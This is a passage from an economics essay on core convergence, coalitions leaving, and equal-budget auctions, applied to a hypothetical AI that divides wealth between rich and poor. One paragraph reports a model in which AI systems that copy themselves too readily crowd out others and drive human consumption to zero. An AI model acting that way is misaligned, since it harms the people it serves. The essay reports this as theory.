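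Vind (1972), in *A Third Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, showed that every allocation outside the core can be blocked by some coalition of any given size short of the whole population. Evren and Hüsseinov see this as an ethical argument for the core, since an arbitrarily large majority could do better by itself than under such an allocation. In the example, though, this majority could consist of all the rich and 99% of the poor, who gain by abandoning the other 1%, and their gain is a poor justification for what happens to the people they abandon.

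"Small" in these theorems means a small share of the population. One millionth of eight billion people is still 8,000 people, who have to find each other. Grodal noted that a lack of communication limits which coalitions can form.

Suitable partners may not be hard to find. *On blocking coalitions* (Greenberg, Weber and Yamazaki, 2004) recounts a theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell that nearly half of all possible coalitions in a large finite economy can block an efficient allocation that is far enough from competitive. The proportion cannot exceed half, because an allocation would not be efficient if a coalition and everybody outside it could both gain by separating. The paper proves that the proportion is also close to half among coalitions of any given relative size.

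In the example, about half of all random groups can block a small transfer to the poor, because about half have slightly more rich than poor members. If the AI gives each poor person an extra 0.3, about 49% of random groups of 1,000 people could block. If it gives an extra 0.01, only about 15% could, because in most groups of that size the numbers of rich and poor are too unequal. Among random groups of a million, almost half could block the 0.01 transfer too.

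People also have to be in contact to form a coalition. Kirman, Oddou and Weber's *Stochastic Communication and Coalition Formation* (1986) lets chance determine who can communicate with whom, and allows coalitions only among people linked directly or through others. Its result requires that the probability of a link not fall too quickly as the population grows. The HET Website considers limiting coalitions to 150 members, the number of people anthropologists say one person can know well. In the rich-and-poor economy, coalitions of up to 150 could block any transfer above about 0.005, or $5 a year.

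Most people would not have to look for partners. Mas-Colell suggested that a few well-informed arbitrageurs, who profit from spotting such opportunities, could bring the economy to equilibrium while everyone else stayed passive. An AI company seeking customers could play this role by inviting the right mix of people to leave together.

### What leaving costs

In all of these results, a gain of any size is a reason to leave. A random group of 513 rich and 487 poor people could block the transfer of 0.3, but each member would gain only about 0.007, or $7 a year, which many people would consider too little to justify changing banks.

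Economists deal with this by defining approximate cores. Myrna Wooders and William Zame, in *Large Games Fair and Stable Outcomes*, use one in which nobody can do better alone and no coalition can make every member better off by more than a fixed amount. We can think of this amount as the cost per person of organising a departure.

In a very large rich-and-poor economy, we can work out how much redistribution such a cost protects. The coalition with the most to gain per member balances the transfers it saves against the imbalance in its goods. Each member gains ε²/(3 − ε), so a transfer is stable if joining costs at least that much. Someone who leaves alone has no organising cost, so each rich person must still get at least 8.49.

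| Cost per leaver, per year | Largest stable transfer to each poor person, per year |
|---|---|
| $0.30 | $30 |
| $3 | $93 |
| $30 | $285 |
| $300 | $515 |

These figures hold for any large population. A cost of $30, or 1% of a poor person's market income, protects a transfer of almost 10%. Such a small cost is enough because the gain from blocking depends on the square of the transfer, which is very small when the transfer is small. A cost one hundred times lower still protects a transfer about a tenth as large.

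This changes what premise 3 means in practice, because without such costs the AI could move only about a ten-millionth of a dollar to each poor person.

*Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups*, a survey by Wooders, reports that approximate cores of large games converge to the core of the continuum. This is consistent with the table, where the cost stays fixed as the population grows, because the room for redistribution disappears only if the cost also falls towards zero. The survey also assumes that groups of limited size can achieve almost all the gains from cooperation, which may not be true of people who share one very large AI.

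The cost of leaving can also keep bad outcomes stable. At $30 per leaver, the AI could give each poor person $315 less than the market would, and no group would find it worthwhile to leave. These figures are annual, so a one-off cost of $300 spread over ten years counts as only about $30. The cost could become very small if AI systems made it cheap to find partners and draw up contracts.

Private information is another obstacle to leaving. The two rich people and one poor person who leave when the AI transfers 0.3 would have 20.785 units of utility between them instead of 20.7. But if the two rich people turned out to have 1% less X than they claimed, the three would have 20.68 and would regret leaving. A small doubt about what the others own can prevent a departure that would benefit all three if the claims were true. People with less to offer than they claim may also be the most eager to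 join such a group.

*On the Failure of Core Convergence in Economies with Asymmetric Information* (Serrano, Vohra and Volij, 2001) shows that the core need not converge when people know different things. Private information also allows more than one definition of the core, since somebody has to decide whether the members of a coalition can pool what they know before they leave. An AI that knew people's circumstances much better than they knew each other's would have some freedom to make that decision.

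### A few very large owners

Aumann excluded owners who matter individually, and gave General Motors as an example. A company that owned most of the world's computing capacity would be another. Economists call such an owner an atom because it has positive measure and is indivisible.

Suppose one person owns everything that belonged to the rich, while the poor remain a continuum. The poor can achieve nothing without this owner, because they have no X. The owner can still avoid any transfer beyond the market outcome by leaving with nearly all the poor, but the poor can no longer turn to a rival. In the core, the owner can now receive anything from 9 to 12 per rich person replaced. No poor person can get more than 3, though the AI may give 3 to one poor person and nothing to another who is identical.

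This agrees with a theorem in Benyamin Shitovitz's *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1973). For any core allocation of a market with large and small traders, there are prices that support the allocation as efficient and at which almost no small trader gets a bundle worth more than their endowment. In the example, having a large owner therefore gives the AI more freedom, but only to favour that owner.

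The reverse happens if the poor act as one and the rich remain separate. The rich can then get anything from 8.49 to 9 each, and the poor from 3 to 3.51. A union of all the poor could therefore make a transfer of up to 0.51 stable, provided that no member could break away. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* says that Gabszewicz and Drèze interpret an atom as such a syndicate, whose members leave all decisions to a representative. It also reports Werner Hildenbrand's objection that the model would require all members to have the same tastes and endowments and to receive the same bundle.

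Shitovitz also proved that the core again contains only competitive equilibria if there are at least two large traders, possibly of different sizes, who all have the same convex preferences and endowments in the same proportions. If two owners split the capital equally and the AI gives them 9.4 per rich person replaced, one of them can leave with all the poor, just as one rich person left with two poor people in the economy with two pairs.

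HET Website illustrates the theorem with a hotel that has a hundred rooms and a rival that has three equally good ones. If the large hotel charges more, the small one can drop its own guests and offer three of the large hotel's guests a better price. This is enough to block the allocation, so the large hotel must charge everyone the competitive price.

I find this hard to believe as an account of real competition, and HET Website is sceptical too. The large hotel could take in the three guests the small one turned away. The core doesn't account for this response because it depends only on whether some group could gain by leaving, not on what the others would do next. A small rival AI provider with little spare capacity might likewise put no real pressure on a dominant one, although the theorem implies that it would.

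A single large owner may also face competition from many small ones. Gabszewicz and Mertens (1971), in *An Equivalence Theorem for the Core of an Economy Whose Atoms Are Not "Too" Big*, show that the core still contains only competitive equilibria if, roughly, there are enough small traders of the same kind as each large one.

Aumann's *Disadvantageous Monopolies* (1973) gives examples in which a monopolist does worse in core allocations than in competitive equilibrium. Small traders may get less than their endowments are worth, as Shitovitz's theorem implies. But the supporting prices can also value the monopolist's good less than competitive prices do, and the monopolist can lose more from this than it takes from the small traders. Since one would expect a monopolist to benefit from its position, such examples cast doubt on the core as a measure of monopoly power. Much of that power comes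 from being able to refuse to trade with others, while blocking depends on what a group can achieve without them.

### As many goods as people

Aumann's model has infinitely many people but finitely many goods. An AI that designed a different medicine, lesson or piece of software for each person might create as many goods as there are people.

Suppose each rich person in the rich-and-poor economy has one particular poor partner, and each pair has its own versions of X and Y that nobody else can use. Four billion pairs then form four billion separate two-person economies. In each, the rich person can get anything from 8.49 to 12 and the poor person the rest, although the market outcome is still 9 and 3. The core does not shrink as the population grows, because nobody can trade outside their pair. There are now as many goods as people, so Anderson's bound on the average budget gap is 24 units,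 more than anyone's endowment is worth.

Joseph Ostroy and William Zame examined this problem in *Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition* (1994). With infinitely many goods, perfect competition requires both that every person be small and that markets be thick. A market is thick, roughly, when people on both sides can find good alternatives to their current partners.

In *Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities* (2001), Rabee Tourky and Nicholas Yannelis say that Aumann's theorem has a hidden assumption that there are many more people than goods. They construct economies with a continuum of people and just as many goods. These economies meet all of Aumann's stated conditions, yet have core allocations that are not competitive equilibria.

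How closely goods substitute for one another matters here, not how many distinct products there are. A million shades of paint may behave like a few dozen goods if people hardly care about the difference between neighbouring shades. Even infinitely many goods can be harmless if a countable list of them approximates all the others closely enough.

What people contribute also matters for an AI. A medicine may suit only one patient, but if the AI makes it with computing power, energy and chemicals that could equally well make another medicine, the owners of those inputs still compete with each other. A coalition that leaves takes its members' inputs and can make whatever they need. Personalised services alone therefore do not give the AI much freedom to redistribute.

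The AI has more freedom when the inputs are personal too. A patient's medical history may be essential for a treatment that nobody else needs, and a teacher may know one student far better than any substitute could. In such cases neither side has a close alternative, so a range of ways to divide the gains stays stable however many other people the AI serves.

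## An AI that leavers can copy, and one that they lose

In the economies considered so far, a departing group can use its goods just as well as the whole of humanity can. This is doubtful with an AI that serves everyone, because access to the AI may be worth more to people than anything they own.

Suppose a raw unit of X or Y makes one finished unit without an AI and 10 with it, and people care only about finished goods. With the AI, a rich and a poor person together have 120 finished units of each good instead of 12, so efficient allocations give the rich person *R* of each and the poor person 120 − *R*. Leavers' productivity, *m*, is the number of finished units a departing group gets from each raw unit. After leaving, a group of *a* rich people and *b* poor people can reach a total utility of *m*√(72*a*(*a* + *b*)). The figures in this example were calculated for this report and are not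 a published result.

### Leavers who can copy the AI

If leavers can take a perfect copy of the AI with them, m is 10 and every number in the original example is ten times larger. The market outcome is 90 for each rich person and 30 for each poor one, and the core shrinks towards it as before. With four billion pairs, the AI could give a poor person only about a billionth of a unit more than 30, so it gains no real freedom to redistribute.

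Debreu and Scarf's theorem covers this case, as Xiong and Zheng (2007) note in *Core equivalence theorem with production*. The theorem allows production if every coalition has the same technology and returns to scale are constant, meaning that any multiple of a possible production plan is also possible.

The proof changes only slightly. A coalition's net trades must now add up to something the technology can produce, rather than to zero. If an allocation is in the core of every replica, no average of preferred trades can be a possible production plan. Because returns are constant, the possible plans form a cone with its tip at zero, and a hyperplane through zero separates this cone from the preferred trades. At the resulting prices, every preferred trade costs at least zero and no production plan makes a profit.

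So nobody profits from the technology. In the example, a raw unit costs ten times as much as a finished one, and the AI's whole contribution goes to the owners of raw goods. The rich person gains 81 and the poor person 27.

### Technologies that differ between groups

Some groups would be better than others at running an AI. Economists represent such differences with a coalition production economy, in which each coalition has its own set of possible production plans. *Core equivalence in coalition production economies* (Lopes and Turchick, 2026) reviews this work and extends the limit theorem. In Werner Hildenbrand's version, a group can do exactly the sum of what its members could do separately. Later versions let a group do more. Lopes and Turchick give the example of football, where one goalkeeper and ten outfield players can do things together that they could not do in smaller groups.

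When returns to scale diminish, production can earn a profit, which a competitive equilibrium must divide so that no group could earn more with its own technology. Giving each person at least what they could earn alone isn't enough. In one of Lopes and Turchick's examples, three people produce together and the third gets the entire profit. The other two could earn nothing alone, but as a pair they can produce about 0.2 units each instead of the 0.17 they were getting, so they leave.

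Böhm (1974), in *The limit of the core of an economy with production*, offered a proof of the limit theorem for such economies. Lopes and Turchick found that the proof tacitly assumes that total profit is zero. In their counterexample, one person owns 4 units of one good and 1 of another, and can turn k units of the first into 2√k of the second. The person does best by using 1 unit of the first good to make 2 of the second, which leaves 3 of each. The supporting prices of the two goods are then equal, so production earns a profit of 1.

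They repair the argument with an idea from Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, who treated each person as an input with a price. Paying people to take part uses up the profit, so the zero-profit proof works again. Arrow and Hahn's own version needed a much stronger assumption, which implied that any individual could carry out alone every plan that the rest of society could carry out at any scale. For a shared AI, this would mean that anyone could run it alone.

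In pure exchange, copying an economy never removes a competitive equilibrium, but with production it can. In another example from the same paper, two people who produce together receive 2.5 and 1.5 units of output in equilibrium. With a second copy of each, one person who receives 2.5 and the two who receive 1.5 can produce about 5.83 units together. That is enough to give the first person 2.5 and the other two about 1.66 each, so the original division is no longer stable and therefore no longer an equilibrium.

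The proof still depends on the assumption that a group consisting of n copies of another can produce exactly n times as much. Groups may gain from having a good mix of people but not from being larger. Lopes and Turchick report an argument by Claude Oddou, based on an earlier example of Böhm's, that the theorem might fail without this assumption.

A shared AI can easily violate this condition. Humanity here is four billion copies of one pair. If humanity gets 10 finished units from each raw unit but a pair that leaves gets fewer, then humanity produces more than four billion times what that pair can. The theorem no longer applies, so we have to work out the core directly.

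### Leavers who lose the AI

Suppose people who leave have no AI, so m is 1. A rich person can still get 8.49 alone, as in the original example. The AI can therefore hold each rich person to about 8.5 out of 120 and give each poor person about 111.5.

A larger population does not change this limit. In the original economy, two rich people and one poor person could end a transfer by leaving together. Now the three would have a total of only 20.8 on their own, compared with about 128.5 with the AI, so the poor person has no reason to join the other two. A rich person's best alternative is to leave by themselves, and that option is the same whether there is one pair or four billion pairs.

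The core is just as wide in the other direction. The AI could give nearly everything to the rich and leave each poor person only 0.15. Below that level, one rich person and about 800 poor people would gain by leaving, even without an AI. An AI that people would be worse off leaving can therefore be very generous to the poor or give them almost nothing.

### Leavers who have a slightly worse AI

If leavers have an AI that is 10% less productive (9 instead of 10), a rich person who leaves alone gets 9 × 8.49, or about 76.4. The AI that serves everyone can therefore give each poor person up to 43.6, about 45% more than the 30 they get in the market outcome.

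In the original economy, a coalition of a rich and b poor people could reach a total of at most 9a + 3b. With productivity m, the limit is m(9a + 3b). If every rich person gets at least 9m and every poor person at least 3m, no coalition can make all its members better off. For m = 9, these minimums are 81 and 27, which add up to 108 of the 120 available per pair, so the AI can distribute the other 12 in any way.

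It can even treat identical people differently. With two pairs, it could give each rich person 81, one poor person 27 and the other 51. Under the original theorem, the poor person who gets 27 could have left with a rich person. Here those two receive 108 together, which is what they could get by leaving.

If the AI gives all of the extra 12 to the poor, each poor person gets 39. The AI can raise this to 43.6, because a rich person can get 81 outside only by trading with poor people who accept 27. Poor people who already get much more from the AI will not leave for 27, so the rich person's alternative is to leave alone and get 76.4.

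The table shows what a poor person can get in a large population for different values of m:

| Leavers' productivity (shared AI: 10) | Least a poor person can get | Most a poor person can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 111.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 77.6 |
| 7.07 | 8.8 | 60 |
| 9 | 16.9 | 43.6 |
| 9.9 | 25.8 | 34.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |

The lower limit is 30 − 3√(100 − m²). The upper limit is 120 − 8.49m for m up to about 9.43, because a rich person leaving alone is the strongest threat in that range. Above 9.43, groups of rich and poor people are the strongest threat again, and the upper limit is 30 + 3√(100 − m²).

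An equal split gives everyone 60. A rich person alone can get 8.49m, which is less than 60 if m is below about 7.07. No mixed group does better, because adding poor members raises the total the group must match, at 60 per member, faster than it raises what the group can produce. An equal split is therefore stable in a population of any size if leavers are at least 30% less productive than those who stay.

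Even a small disadvantage for leavers protects a fair amount of redistribution. With m = 9.9, leavers lose only 1% of their productivity, but the AI can raise a poor person's share by 14%. This is because people have very little to gain by escaping a small transfer, which is also why a small cost of organising a departure has a similar effect.

If leavers were more productive than the shared AI, no division would be stable. With m = 11, any group with equal numbers of rich and poor people could produce 132 per pair. No matter how the AI divided the 120 per pair, some half of humanity with equal numbers of rich and poor people would get no more than half the total and would gain by leaving. Leavers could be more productive if an AI tailored to one culture or profession served its users much better than a universal one. Böhm (1988), in *Returns to size vs returns to scale*, argues that a condition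 called balancedness, rather than any particular kind of returns to scale, guarantees a nonempty core. Roughly, balancedness means that if people divided their time among several groups, those groups together could not produce more than everyone could in a single group.

So a large number of people does not by itself force market outcomes. It only ensures that a potential leaver can find whatever partners they want. How much pressure this puts on the AI depends on what the group could do without it. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI must deliver market outcomes has to find this out about its users, because economic theory can't supply the answer. Inoue (2010), in *Representation of TU games by coalition production economies*, proves that any pattern of group payoffs that members can freely share can arise from some coalition production economy.

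### Owning a share of the AI

The model assumes that leavers either have an AI or do not, but they might own part of the shared one. Xiong and Zheng study economies in which people own shares in firms, and a departing group may own only part of a firm it needs.

In one of their examples, each firm belongs half to a person who owns its input and half to a partner, and its plans change only if both agree. In competitive equilibrium, the input owner gets 0.75 units of output and the partner 1.25. A division of 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the input owner's dividend to the partner, is also in the core, however many copies of the economy there are. If shareholders can default on their obligations, an input owner who leaves without the partner loses control of the firm and therefore loses the same dividend, so leaving doesn't help.

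Joint ownership does not always have this effect. The people in the example are content to have none of the input good. If everyone instead strictly preferred having some of every good, as they do with the utility √(XY), and shareholders could not default, the core would again converge to competitive equilibrium.

Xiong and Zheng also discuss a rule under which nobody can use the technology if anyone secedes. A group that wants a different arrangement must then leave outsiders with at least as much of every good as those outsiders own. If production uses up one good to make another and everyone has a share in a firm, only the whole population can meet this condition. The core then contains every Pareto efficient allocation, including one that gives everything to a single person, and it does not shrink as the economy grows. This is more extreme than losing the AI, because people cannot block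 an allocation by withdrawing with their own goods. Xiong and Zheng count the result against the rule and leave open how to define the core when people can opt out of a property arrangement.

The terms on which people leave can also matter as much as the technology. *A Measure of Social Loss for Production Economies with Externalities* (Graziano and Platino, 2022) points out that the core grows when leavers have stricter obligations towards the people who stay. It also shows that an allocation is in the core exactly when no coalition could keep its members as well off with fewer resources.

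We can apply this test to an equal split when leavers have a perfect copy of the AI. A rich person could leave, match the 60 they were getting, and still have 29% of their goods left over. A charge of 29% of everything leavers own would therefore make the equal split stable. The charge has the same effect as lowering their productivity from 10 to 7.07. Whether anyone may impose it is a question about property rather than technology, because it depends on whose endowments the AI should respect.

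### What leavers could really obtain

The most obvious alternative to a shared AI is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it. If the shared AI were open-weight, leavers with enough computing power could have productivity close to 10. Otherwise they would need to find or build a substitute.

People often describe the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones as a lag in months. The lag is useful for forecasting, but finding m also requires knowing how fast the shared AI improves. Suppose the leavers' AI is exactly as good as the shared one was six months ago. If the shared AI's productivity doubles every year, leavers have a productivity of 10/√2, or about 7.07, and an equal split is only just stable. If it grows by 10% a year, leavers have about 9.5, and the AI can make only a moderate transfer, giving a poor person no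 more than 39.

Redistribution based on a technological lead may therefore not last. If progress slowed from doubling each year to 10% a year, an equal split would become unstable even with the same six-month lag. A designer who wanted the division to survive such a slowdown would have to rely on only part of the lead from the start.

A lag measured on benchmarks has another weakness, because benchmarks test how well models solve chosen problems, while m measures how much people can produce with their own resources. An older model may translate a letter as well as a newer one, so a group that mainly wants translation may lose almost nothing by leaving. But the older model may be nearly useless to patients who need a drug that only the newest model can design. The two groups then have different values of m, even though the lag is the same.

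Leavers also need chips and electricity. Suppose they have a perfect copy of the AI but only enough computing power to process two thirds of each of their goods, and must process the rest without an AI. They get 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 finished units from every three raw ones, so m is 7. An equal split is now stable, even though the copy is perfect.

A blocking coalition can use only computing power that its members own. Real leavers might rent it from others, which would improve their alternative. But the owners might refuse, or charge so much that leaving was no longer worthwhile. Estimating m therefore requires knowing who controls the hardware, on what terms they would rent it out, and how good the available models are.

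Free copies would help the poor only indirectly, by letting rich people compete for the Y that poor people own. With m = 9, the AI cannot push a poor person below 16.9, because one rich person and four poor ones could then do better by leaving together. If copying were easy but a single owner controlled all the computing power, the poor would lose this protection.

### Staying without a way out

An arrangement may be stable only because people have no better alternative. When leavers lose the AI, a division that gives each rich person 8.5 out of 120 is stable, but this is almost exactly what they could get if the AI did not exist. A division that gives each poor person 0.15 is also stable. It would be strange to say that people had consented to either division merely because they did not leave.

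One might reply that sharing the AI gives people good reasons to stay. Under an equal split, a rich person has 60, about seven times what they could get alone. An agreement is not forced just because the alternatives are worse. Someone may willingly keep a well-paid job because every other job pays less.

I think this reply works only if we know why the alternative is worse. Suppose the AI is productive because everyone shares it, perhaps because it learns from the whole population, and no smaller group could build anything comparable. A rich person who gets 60 gains about 51.5 from cooperation. Now suppose anyone could copy the AI perfectly, but its developers forbid copying. Without the ban, the same rich person would get 90, so the ban leaves them 30 worse off. The core is the same in both cases because m is 1 in both, so we can't tell from the core whether people stay with the AI for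 its benefits or because it prevents them from leaving.

A stricter standard would let leavers copy whatever they could without harming others, and let the AI redistribute only what cooperation adds beyond that. If leavers could then reach a productivity of 9, the AI would have about 12 units per pair to distribute freely instead of 108. Rich people would have a real choice, but the poor could receive much less than under a ban on copying. The stricter standard would also guarantee the poor at least 16.9 instead of 0.15, which matters if the AI might not favour them.

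This standard still takes the present distribution of property for granted. Someone who thinks the rich are not entitled to all of their X will not agree that redistributing it requires the consent of the rich.

People can also become less able to leave after they join. Suppose that, after years of relying on the AI, they have forgotten how to process goods without it and can make only half a finished unit from each raw one. A rich person alone would then get 4.24 instead of 8.49, so the AI could give the rich less than they had before it existed, and nobody would leave. To prevent this, a designer could promise each person at least what they could have had when they joined, or pay to maintain the skills and equipment they would need to leave.

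## Equal budgets before trade

An AI that wants more equality can change what people own before they trade, instead of correcting the result afterwards. In the rich-and-poor economy, moving 6 units of X from each rich person to a poor one makes equality a competitive equilibrium, so the equal outcome is market-like, as the argument for market outcomes requires. It lasts only if people who leave take the goods they were reassigned, not the ones they used to own.

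### An auction with equal money

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a well-known version of this idea in his 1981 article "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources". He imagined shipwreck survivors who divide everything on an uninhabited island by auction. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and prices change until every item has a buyer and nobody wants to bid differently.

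The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test: nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Course notes from Pomona College explain that a person who preferred another bundle would have bid for the things in it. "Envy" here means only this preference and involves no ill feeling. The auction also provides a measure of the size of a share. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* describe the price of a thing as the cost of denying it to other people, so people with equal budgets impose equal costs on each other.

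Economists had already studied the same test. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits Duncan Foley with making it known in 1967. Economists call the result of such an auction an equal-income equilibrium, a competitive equilibrium in which everyone has the same budget. The simplest way to reach one is to give each person an equal share of every good and let them trade.

When everyone has the same tastes, as in the rich-and-poor economy, there is nothing to trade after an equal division. Suppose instead that an X-lover and a Y-lover each start with 6 units of X and 6 of Y. The X-lover's utility is X^(3/4)·Y^(1/4) and the Y-lover's is X^(1/4)·Y^(3/4), so each gives their preferred good three times the weight of the other. Without trade, each has a utility of 6.

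With these utilities, the X-lover spends three quarters of any budget on X and the Y-lover one quarter. At equal prices of 1, each has 12 to spend, so the X-lover buys 9 of X and 3 of Y, and the Y-lover buys 3 of X and 9 of Y. Together they buy exactly the 12 units available of each good. Each person's utility rises from 6 with identical bundles to about 6.84, while the other's bundle would give them only 3.95.

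### From fairness between groups to equal budgets

The envy test alone doesn't require equal budgets. Suppose the AI gives the X-lover 9.5 units of X and 3.56 of Y, and the Y-lover the remaining 2.5 and 8.44. This is efficient, and neither person envies the other. The X-lover's utility is 7.43 and the Y-lover's is 6.22, so both do better than with an equal share of each good. But at the prices that support this allocation, a unit of X is worth 1.125 units of Y, so the X-lover's bundle is worth 14.25 units of Y and the Y-lover's is worth 11.25.

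Copying these two people doesn't rule out their allocation, because the copies don't envy anyone either. More generally, Thomson notes that replication need not shrink the set of efficient, envy-free allocations to the equal-income equilibria. In this respect, the envy test is weaker than the core.

A wide variety of tastes can close the gap. Thomson reports a 1976 theorem by Hal Varian about a continuum of people whose tastes vary continuously. Every efficient and envy-free allocation in which the bundles also vary smoothly is an equal-income equilibrium. Roughly, two people with nearly the same tastes want nearly the same things, so one would envy the other if their budgets differed noticeably. A chain of such neighbours connects the X-lovers with the Y-lovers, so budgets have to be equal along the whole chain.

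*Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) surveys similar results for smoothly varying populations. Some replace the absence of envy with the condition that nobody can gain by misreporting their characteristics. This condition matters for an AI that has to ask people what they want.

A stricter test works without such variety. Zhou (1992), in *Strictly fair allocations in large exchange economies*, calls an efficient allocation strictly fair if nobody prefers the average bundle of any group to their own bundle. The allocation above fails this test in a large population. A group with four Y-lovers for every X-lover averages 3.9 units of X and 7.46 of Y per person. A Y-lover would get a utility of about 6.35 from that average bundle, more than the 6.22 from their own.

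Zhou proves that strictly fair allocations coincide with equal-income equilibria in large economies when utility functions are differentiable (they have no kinks). *Absence of Envy Among “Neighbors” can be Enough* (Donnini and Pesce, 2019) gives a short proof of a more general result. Suppose some people's bundles are worth less than the average at the supporting prices. Each of them already has the best bundle they can get for that money. Exchanging a small fraction of it for the same fraction of a more valuable bundle would take them beyond their budget, and because utility is smooth, they would prefer the result if the fraction is small enough. In a large population, some group's average bundle comes as close as we like to this mixture, so they envy that group. Conversely, if all bundles have the same value, so does every group's average, and nobody prefers an average to the bundle they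 chose.

The theorem assumes that no single trader is large. Donnini and Pesce (2021), in *Fairness and Formation Rules of Coalitions*, report a further result of Zhou's for economies with large traders. At a strictly fair allocation, all the small traders have equal budgets, but a large trader may have a bigger one. An owner of much of the world's computing capacity could therefore stay richer than everyone else under a strictly fair allocation.

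Donnini and Pesce show that nothing changes if people compare themselves only with small groups, but more allocations may pass if they compare themselves only with groups above a certain size. In the example, a Y-lover who gets 6.22 envies no group that contains more than four fifths of the population, because any group that large has too many X-lovers.

People may also compare themselves only with others in their own country or profession. In one of Donnini and Pesce's examples, half the population has the utility XY and receives 1 unit of X and 4/3 units of Y, while the other half has the utility X²Y and receives 1 unit of X and 2/3 of a unit of Y. Nobody envies anyone in their own half, but budgets in the first half are a third larger than in the second. If the groups overlap so that shared members link them all in a chain, the absence of envy within each group is enough to make everyone's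 budget equal.

An earlier theorem looks similar but has very different consequences for the poor. Jaskold-Gabszewicz (1975), in *Coalitional Fairness of Allocations in Pure Exchange Economies*, calls an allocation "c-fair" if no coalition could benefit from making another coalition's net trade instead of its own. According to Thomson, the c-fair allocations are exactly the core when there are no large traders. They are therefore the competitive equilibria reached by trading from what people already own.

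The original market outcome, 9 for each rich person and 3 for each poor one, is c-fair. A poor person cannot make the rich person's trade, which gives up 3 units of X, because the poor own no X. A rich person who made the poor person's trade would have 15 units of X and 3 of Y, for a utility of 6.7 instead of 9. The outcome is c-fair despite the inequality because c-fairness compares what people trade, not what they have. Thomson (1980) observes in *Equity in Exchange Economies* that an initial allocation that favours some people will generally lead to a final one that does too, even if the trading itself is fair.

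Fairness between groups thus leads to equal budgets only if we compare people's whole bundles, or if people start equal. Comparing whole bundles is a moral choice, which a rich person may reject. Envying a group's average bundle also doesn't give anyone the power to obtain it, so these theorems offer a reason to want equal budgets but don't give the rich a reason to stay.

### Equal currency for AI agents

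*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of Dworkin's auction for AI agents that trade with each other on behalf of their users. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency. With their users' permission, the agents would bid for a shared pool of resources, which could include computing power, access to proprietary datasets, priority for urgent tasks and specialised tools. The agents would not be for sale. If users regularly received more of the currency, the division of resources could change with their priorities.

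The goal is for no user to prefer another's resources and unspent currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues want the outcome to depend on what people care about and not on the advantages they start with. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains the same distinction in Dworkin's theory, which accepts inequalities that arise because some people choose to save more or do more profitable work.

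But giving agents equal currency doesn't make them equally capable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one to trade for them, would need another way to have their preferences count.

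Even a small misunderstanding can eliminate a user's entire gain from trade, despite equal budgets. If one X-lover's agent wrongly believes that its user values both goods equally, it buys 6 of each at the market price, and the user gets 6 instead of 6.84.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, examine such mistakes using Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's model of a competitive economy as a benchmark. Agents that can easily search for products and compare prices should bring real markets closer to this model, where the two welfare theorems hold. But an agent that knows its user's preferences imperfectly may buy the wrong things at given prices. If many agents make mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say that prices are not distorted in this way if each consumer has little effect on them and the mistakes are independent and average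 out to zero.

Suppose instead that all the X-lovers' agents make the same mistake and spend half of each budget on X. The price of X falls to 0.6, so each X-lover gets 8 units of X and 4.8 of Y, and each Y-lover gets 4 of X and 7.2 of Y. Cheaper X raises the X-lovers' utility to 7.04, while the Y-lovers' falls to 6.22. Budgets are still equal and nobody envies anybody, but the outcome is inefficient. With better agents, the two groups could leave together and divide the goods so that each X-lover had 9.2 of X and 3.2 of Y, which would make everyone better off. Equal budgets therefore guarantee stability only if agents represent their users accurately.

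Hadfield and Koh also describe a more serious failure, from a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. If buyers can't fully distinguish well-functioning machines from ones that copy themselves too readily, the machines that copy too readily take over and human consumption falls to zero. Equal budgets would not help in such an economy.

A later paper, *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026), uses this kind of model to develop both welfare theorems for a production economy of AI agents. The agents are the producers and the firm that coordinates them is the consumer, so there are no rich and poor people to redistribute between.

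### What a leaver takes along

A rich person who can leave with their original 12 units of X and 6 of Y has no reason to accept a utility of 6, since they can get 8.485 alone and 9 with partners in a large population.

Equality also fails if leavers can recover only part of what they lost. The table shows the only stable outcome in a large population when rich leavers can take back some of their 6 reassigned units of X and poor leavers must return the same amount.

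| Share of the reassigned X that goes back to its old owner on leaving | Each rich person gets | Each poor person gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 1% | 6.03 | 5.97 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 9 | 3 |

The rules for leaving effectively determine everyone's endowments. If an AI announces equal budgets but lets the rich reclaim half of their X when they leave, it has really assigned each rich person 9 units of X and each poor person 3.

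A virtual currency enforces part of the assignment automatically, because its credits are worthless to anyone who leaves the system. But the computers on which people spend their credits remain valuable outside the system. If private owners lent the computers to the pool and can withdraw them, they still have their old endowments. If a public body owns the computers, people who leave have no claim to them beyond what the rules allow.

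Equal credits also lose much of their effect if rich users can buy more with ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues consider allowing people to exchange the two currencies, but want regulation to ensure that this doesn't defeat the purpose of the virtual one. Strictly separating the currencies would protect equality within the system but would leave the much larger inequality outside it untouched.

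An AI can equalize budgets without taking anyone's property if it creates enough new wealth. Suppose that for each pair of one rich and one poor person, it uses resources nobody owned to produce 6 extra units of each good, and gives them all to the poor person. The poor person now owns 6 units of X and 12 of Y, while the rich person still has 12 of X and 6 of Y. At equal prices, both have 18 to spend and end up with 9 units of each good. The rich person gets as much as they did from the market without the AI. If people who leave can take only their old property, nobody has a reason to leave.

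People could also dispute who owns the new wealth. If each person who leaves could take an equal share of it, 3 units of each good, the stable outcome would be 12 for each rich person and 6 for each poor one. The AI can use all of the new wealth to reduce inequality only if the rich have no claim to a share they could take with them and can't copy the AI to produce that wealth themselves.

### Who may assign endowments

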